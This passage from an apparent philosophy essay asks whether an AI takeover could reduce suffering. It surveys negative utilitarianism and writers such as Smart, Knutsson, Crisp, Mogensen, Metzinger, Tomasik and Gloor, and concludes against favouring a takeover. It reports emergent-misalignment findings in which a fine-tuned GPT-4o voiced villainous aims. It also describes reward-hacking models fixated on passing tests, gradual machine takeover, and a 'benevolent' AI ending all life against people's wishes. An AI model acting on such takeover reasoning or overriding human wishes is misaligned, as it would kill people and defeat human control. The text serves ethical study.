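The code contained nothing about enslaving people. The model seems to have treated secretly harmful code as something a malicious character would write, and then behaved like that character in other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this explanation. A pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona" strongly influenced the behaviour, and training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's usual answers.

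The altered GPT-4o sounded more like a film villain than a paperclip maximiser, presumably because its training data contained so many villains. A machine with an arbitrary goal would have no particular reason to enslave anyone. If a more powerful AI went wrong in the way these models did, its goals might involve people, power and cruelty, and it would be closer to a near miss than to a paperclip maximiser. That would mean a greater risk of suffering, since a paperclip maximiser would cause relatively little suffering because of its indifference.

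However, the experiments measured what models said, and a model that says alarming things in a fifth of its answers to selected questions doesn't necessarily have a lasting goal, let alone one it would pursue across a galaxy. The harmless training also worked quickly, which suggests that the villainous persona was easy to remove as well as to produce.

Systems could also become more alien as they improve. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with clear measures of success, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. A model trained this way could end up with passing tests as almost its only goal, and the human writing it first learned from might affect its language more than its goals. If it became powerful enough to take over, it might fill the galaxy with trivial programs and machines for testing them, which would not be very different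 from filling it with paperclips.

Tomasik gives another reason to expect something like a paperclip maximiser, which doesn't depend on how any single AI is trained. He thinks humans would probably lose control gradually. Machines would become useful trading partners, then put people out of business, and finally gain enough political influence to run the world. He compares the world economy to a paperclip maximiser because it already pursues output in ways nobody in particular has chosen. An economy run by machines might keep expanding without any of them having a simple goal. It might also retain some human habits, such as making entertainment or keeping animals, long after no humans were left to enjoy them.

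## Whether less suffering would make a takeover better

Even if a paperclip maximiser left the universe with less suffering than any likely alternative, it would still kill about eight billion people, most of whom would rather live. Whether the outcome would be better depends on what matters besides suffering, and how much.

### Counting only suffering

Negative utilitarianism is the view that we should do whatever leads to the least suffering. On this view, happiness matters only insofar as it reduces suffering. If a takeover would lead to 60 units of suffering and human control to 100, a negative utilitarian has to prefer the takeover, even if human control would also bring a trillion happy lives.

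Weaker versions count happiness too but give suffering extra weight. Let H be total happiness, S total suffering and w the weight:

value = H − wS

Traditional utilitarianism sets w to 1. If a takeover loses an amount of happiness ΔH and prevents an amount of suffering ΔS, it is an improvement when

w > ΔH/ΔS

Suppose the human-controlled future in the example would also contain 10,000 units of happiness, and the takeover would contain none. The threshold is then 10,000/40, so the takeover is better only if suffering has more than 250 times the weight of happiness. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight would therefore consider the takeover much worse, while a weight of a thousand would make it better. If a takeover loses happiness and prevents no suffering, no weight on suffering can make it better.

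The Center for Reducing Suffering lists academics who have held views like these. Two of them, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, say they belong to "the negative utilitarian family", but they accept the best-known objection to the strong version.

### The benevolent world-exploder

The standard statement of that objection is R. N. Smart's short article *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If only suffering counted, the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought using the weapon would plainly be wicked, and suggested a utilitarian reason, that many of the victims would probably have enjoyed their lives.

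Smart was responding to Karl Popper, who had proposed that we aim for the least avoidable suffering for all. Popper also opposed tyranny, and a ruler who kills everyone is presumably a tyrant. Smart answered that even a kindly tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer after this ruler had killed everyone.

Releasing a paperclip maximiser would be much worse than using Smart's weapon, which would kill everyone painlessly and leave nothing behind that could suffer. Anyone who would refuse to use the weapon therefore has even more reason not to release the maximiser. A negative utilitarian who would use the weapon might still refuse to release the maximiser, because its robots and simulations might suffer.

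Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism is just as vulnerable. It implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings who had slightly more well-being in total, even if the victims were living in a paradise. Dale Jamieson discussed this problem in 1984, but Knutsson finds that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite the objection to negative utilitarianism.

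Suppose human control would lead to 1,000 units of well-being on balance, but the paperclip maximiser's robots would enjoy mining so much that a takeover would lead to 1,001. A traditional utilitarian would have to prefer the takeover, but a negative utilitarian would oppose it if the robots also suffered more than people and animals would have under human control.

Knutsson thinks it is harder to justify killing for the sake of more happiness than killing to prevent something worse. We already accept some killing to prevent harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. These cases only partly support him, because the animal is in pain and the would-be murderer is dangerous, while the ruler would kill billions of people who were neither in agony nor a threat to anyone.

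Knutsson also denies that positive well-being exists. He says he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral, and that after a major accomplishment he has mainly felt relief. If he is right about everyone, extinction deprives nobody of anything good. He doesn't insist that people who report joy are mistaken about their experiences, since the disagreement may be over what to call the experiences. He is unsure what more either side can say.

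His comparison is a good reply to traditional utilitarians, but it does not answer someone who thinks that killing everyone would be wrong in both cases.

### What people would lose

Many people believe that it is wrong to kill someone against their will, even to prevent suffering. This is mainly a rule about what people may do, so anyone who deliberately releases the machine breaks it. The rule's implications are less clear for a takeover that nobody intended or could have foreseen. But such a takeover can still be a catastrophe, just as an earthquake that kills thousands is a catastrophe although nobody has done anything wrong.

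One reason to call a takeover a catastrophe, taken from Smart, is that its victims would lose the happiness they would otherwise have had. A weakness of this argument is that happy robots could in principle restore the total amount of happiness.

Nothing could make up for lost projects and relationships in the same way. Suppose a woman is restoring a boat with her daughter. She wants the two of them to finish it, and a painless death would prevent that even if she never knew she was going to die. Creating a million happy robots wouldn't complete their project or replace her daughter. People also care about things meant to outlast them, such as a language or a family farm, and a paperclip maximiser would end those too.

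In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to build some of this into a negative theory by counting frustrated needs, including the need for autonomy, rather than only suffering. Painlessly killing people who want to live can then still be bad for them, and he hopes this avoids a duty to end all sentient life.

### How much happiness outweighs pain

In December 2012, Carl Shulman wrote a detailed rebuttal to Tomasik's early warnings about future suffering. Tomasik replied that most of Shulman's points made no difference to negative utilitarians or to people who lean that way, as he did. He said he would need thousands of years of happy life to accept one minute of burning at the stake.

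Two thousand years contain just over a billion minutes, so Tomasik was giving a minute of burning at least a billion times the weight of a happy minute. He thought the expected amounts of happiness and suffering in the future would probably be within a few orders of magnitude of each other, even if he expected more happiness. Suppose there will be 1,000 happy minutes for every minute as bad as burning. The suffering then counts for a million times as much as the happiness if the weight is a billion, but only a tenth as much if the weight is 100.

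Tomasik's conclusion could therefore stand even if Shulman is right about how happy the future will be. Tomasik did concede that the rebuttal made him think the future was more likely to be good on balance by the standards of people who consider burning less bad than he does.

However, the weight of a billion applies only to some of the worst pain imaginable. Tomasik would presumably accept an hour of mild hunger for much less than 100,000 years of happiness. If most of the suffering that a takeover prevented were mild, even he might think the lost happiness mattered more.

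### Suffering that nothing could outweigh

Some philosophers take seriously the idea that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering. In *Pessimism about the Future*, Roger Crisp imagines an asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again. He argues that it is at least as reasonable to think this would be good overall as to think it would be bad or to suspend judgement, though he doesn't claim that it would be good. His main example of such suffering is an hour of torture by electric shock, and he thinks one could reasonably judge that no quantity of pleasure, friendship, knowledge or art would compensate for it.

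If some pain is too bad for happiness to outweigh, it is hard to say where such pain begins. Suppose a long series of hours starts with the pain of a hangnail and ends with torture, and each hour is very slightly worse than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a tiny increase in pain has to turn one that happiness can outweigh into one that it can't. Crisp compares this with baldness, since we can tell that a perfectly smooth head is bald without knowing exactly how many hairs would make the difference.

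The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen discussed a view of this kind, lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He has shown that it follows from assumptions many people would accept. One is that adding happy lives makes the world worse if enough bad lives come with them, even if those lives are only just bad. Another is that some number of people living in constant torture would be worse than any number of people whose only complaint is an occasional irritating buzz.

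Roughly, enough of the buzzing lives can outweigh any number of wonderful ones, and the tortured lives are worse than all the buzzing ones. Given some more technical assumptions, the tortured lives therefore outweigh any number of wonderful ones. If tortured lives are bound to occur eventually, it seems to follow that it would be better if all sentient life ended. One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting an assumption, or by setting the threshold at suffering so extreme that nobody will ever experience it.

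On this view, a takeover could reduce total suffering and still be worse. Suppose the machine ended trillions of short, hard animal lives, none of them bad enough to cross the threshold, and then tortured a few simulated minds to carry out a threat. Total suffering might fall, but the torture would matter more than all the suffering the animals had been spared.

Mogensen still suspects that extinction would be very bad, although he thinks the arguments should make us less certain. People who favour extinction for the sake of animals assume that we will keep treating them as we do now. He points out that nearly all of humanity came to prohibit slavery relatively suddenly, and a similar change could happen for animals. He also suggests that the best human lives might be good enough to outweigh any number of lives that are only just bad, but he warns that we should be suspicious of such a convenient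 conclusion.

Mogensen also mentions the paperclip maximiser, because it would destroy the biosphere along with humanity. He calls this "pretty terrible for these wild animals", whereas the optimist counts it as the main benefit. Mogensen sees no especially strong reason to think that suffering predominates in nature, and if most wild animals have good lives, their destruction is a further loss.

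### A machine that ends life out of compassion

In a 2017 essay, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a superintelligence that, unlike a paperclip maximiser, is wholly benevolent and understands our minds better than we do. It reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing, and that we fail to see how bad our lives are because evolution gave us a powerful bias towards staying alive. So it gently brings life to an end for our own sake. Metzinger called this scenario benevolent artificial anti-natalism, after the view that it is wrong to bring new sentient beings into existence. He presented it as a thought experiment, not as a forecast or a recommendation.

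Both machines would leave the Earth without people or animals. Metzinger's machine would look for a painless way to do this and avoid experiments that hurt anyone, but a paperclip maximiser would use a painful method if that let it make slightly more paperclips. Evidence that robots can suffer would be a strong argument against a takeover by the paperclip maximiser, while Metzinger's machine could respond to the same evidence by building different robots.

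Metzinger's machine is therefore much closer to Smart's ruler, and the objections to it are almost entirely ethical. The machine would override the wishes of everyone who wanted to live because it assumed it knew better. The paperclip maximiser would also override those wishes, without even intending to do good.

### What suffering-focused writers recommend

The writers who have thought most about the question advise even people who care mainly about suffering not to hope for a takeover or help one along. Knutsson expects that trying to kill everyone with AI would never be a negative utilitarian's best option, because the AI might create vastly more beings that suffer as it spread through space.

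Shulman encouraged Tomasik to cooperate with people who want to colonise space, which Tomasik resisted at first. Tomasik thinks suffering reducers have only a tiny chance of stopping colonisation altogether and would do better to bargain for part of what they want. For example, if fighting colonisation had a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering it would cause, and a deal had a 50% chance of preventing a fifth of it, the deal would prevent ten times as much suffering in expectation.

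Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any single round, but both do better if they keep cooperating. In tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the most successful strategies never betrayed first. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers shouldn't be the first to betray space colonisers, though they should be ready to withdraw cooperation for a while if they get nothing in return. Donors on opposite sides could start cooperating now by agreeing to fund something they both support instead of cancelling out each other's donations.

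He also worries that most people, who already want to prevent suffering, might turn against the whole cause if they associated it with a few dangerous fanatics.

Another recommendation is to make a takeover less harmful if it happens. Tomasik, for example, suggests that people try to influence what kind of AI we would get if we lost control. In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Lukas Gloor gives a reason to concentrate on the worst cases. He expects future suffering to be distributed like deaths in war, where a few enormous conflicts account for most of the total. If an AI does end up with the wrong goals, he thinks the best we could hope for is that its machinery feels nothing.

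In a separate 2016 paper, Gloor called for "fail-safe" measures. He argued that researchers should identify the futures we least want and steer AI away from them, which may be much easier than getting everything right. One such measure is the worthless sheet of paper described earlier, which would distract an AI whose goal had been reversed. Another is anything that makes an AI less likely to create suffering minds or threaten to hurt them, whatever its other goals.

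These measures are especially attractive because we don't know whether a takeover would reduce suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover has a 10% chance of happening and is equally likely to lead to 50 or 400 units of suffering, an average of 225. Preventing the takeover reduces expected suffering if human control would lead to 200 units, but increases it if human control would lead to 300. Someone who can't tell which figure is right doesn't know whether to help or hinder the takeover. But a precaution that cut the worse takeover outcome from 400 units to 200 would reduce expected suffering by 10 units in either case.

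The same uncertainty is a reason to cooperate. If Tomasik spent his life obstructing technology that would have prevented more suffering than it caused, he would make things worse. A deal that made future technology more humane would help whether or not that technology reduced suffering overall. People who care more about happiness could support such precautions too, as long as the precautions didn't make a takeover more likely.
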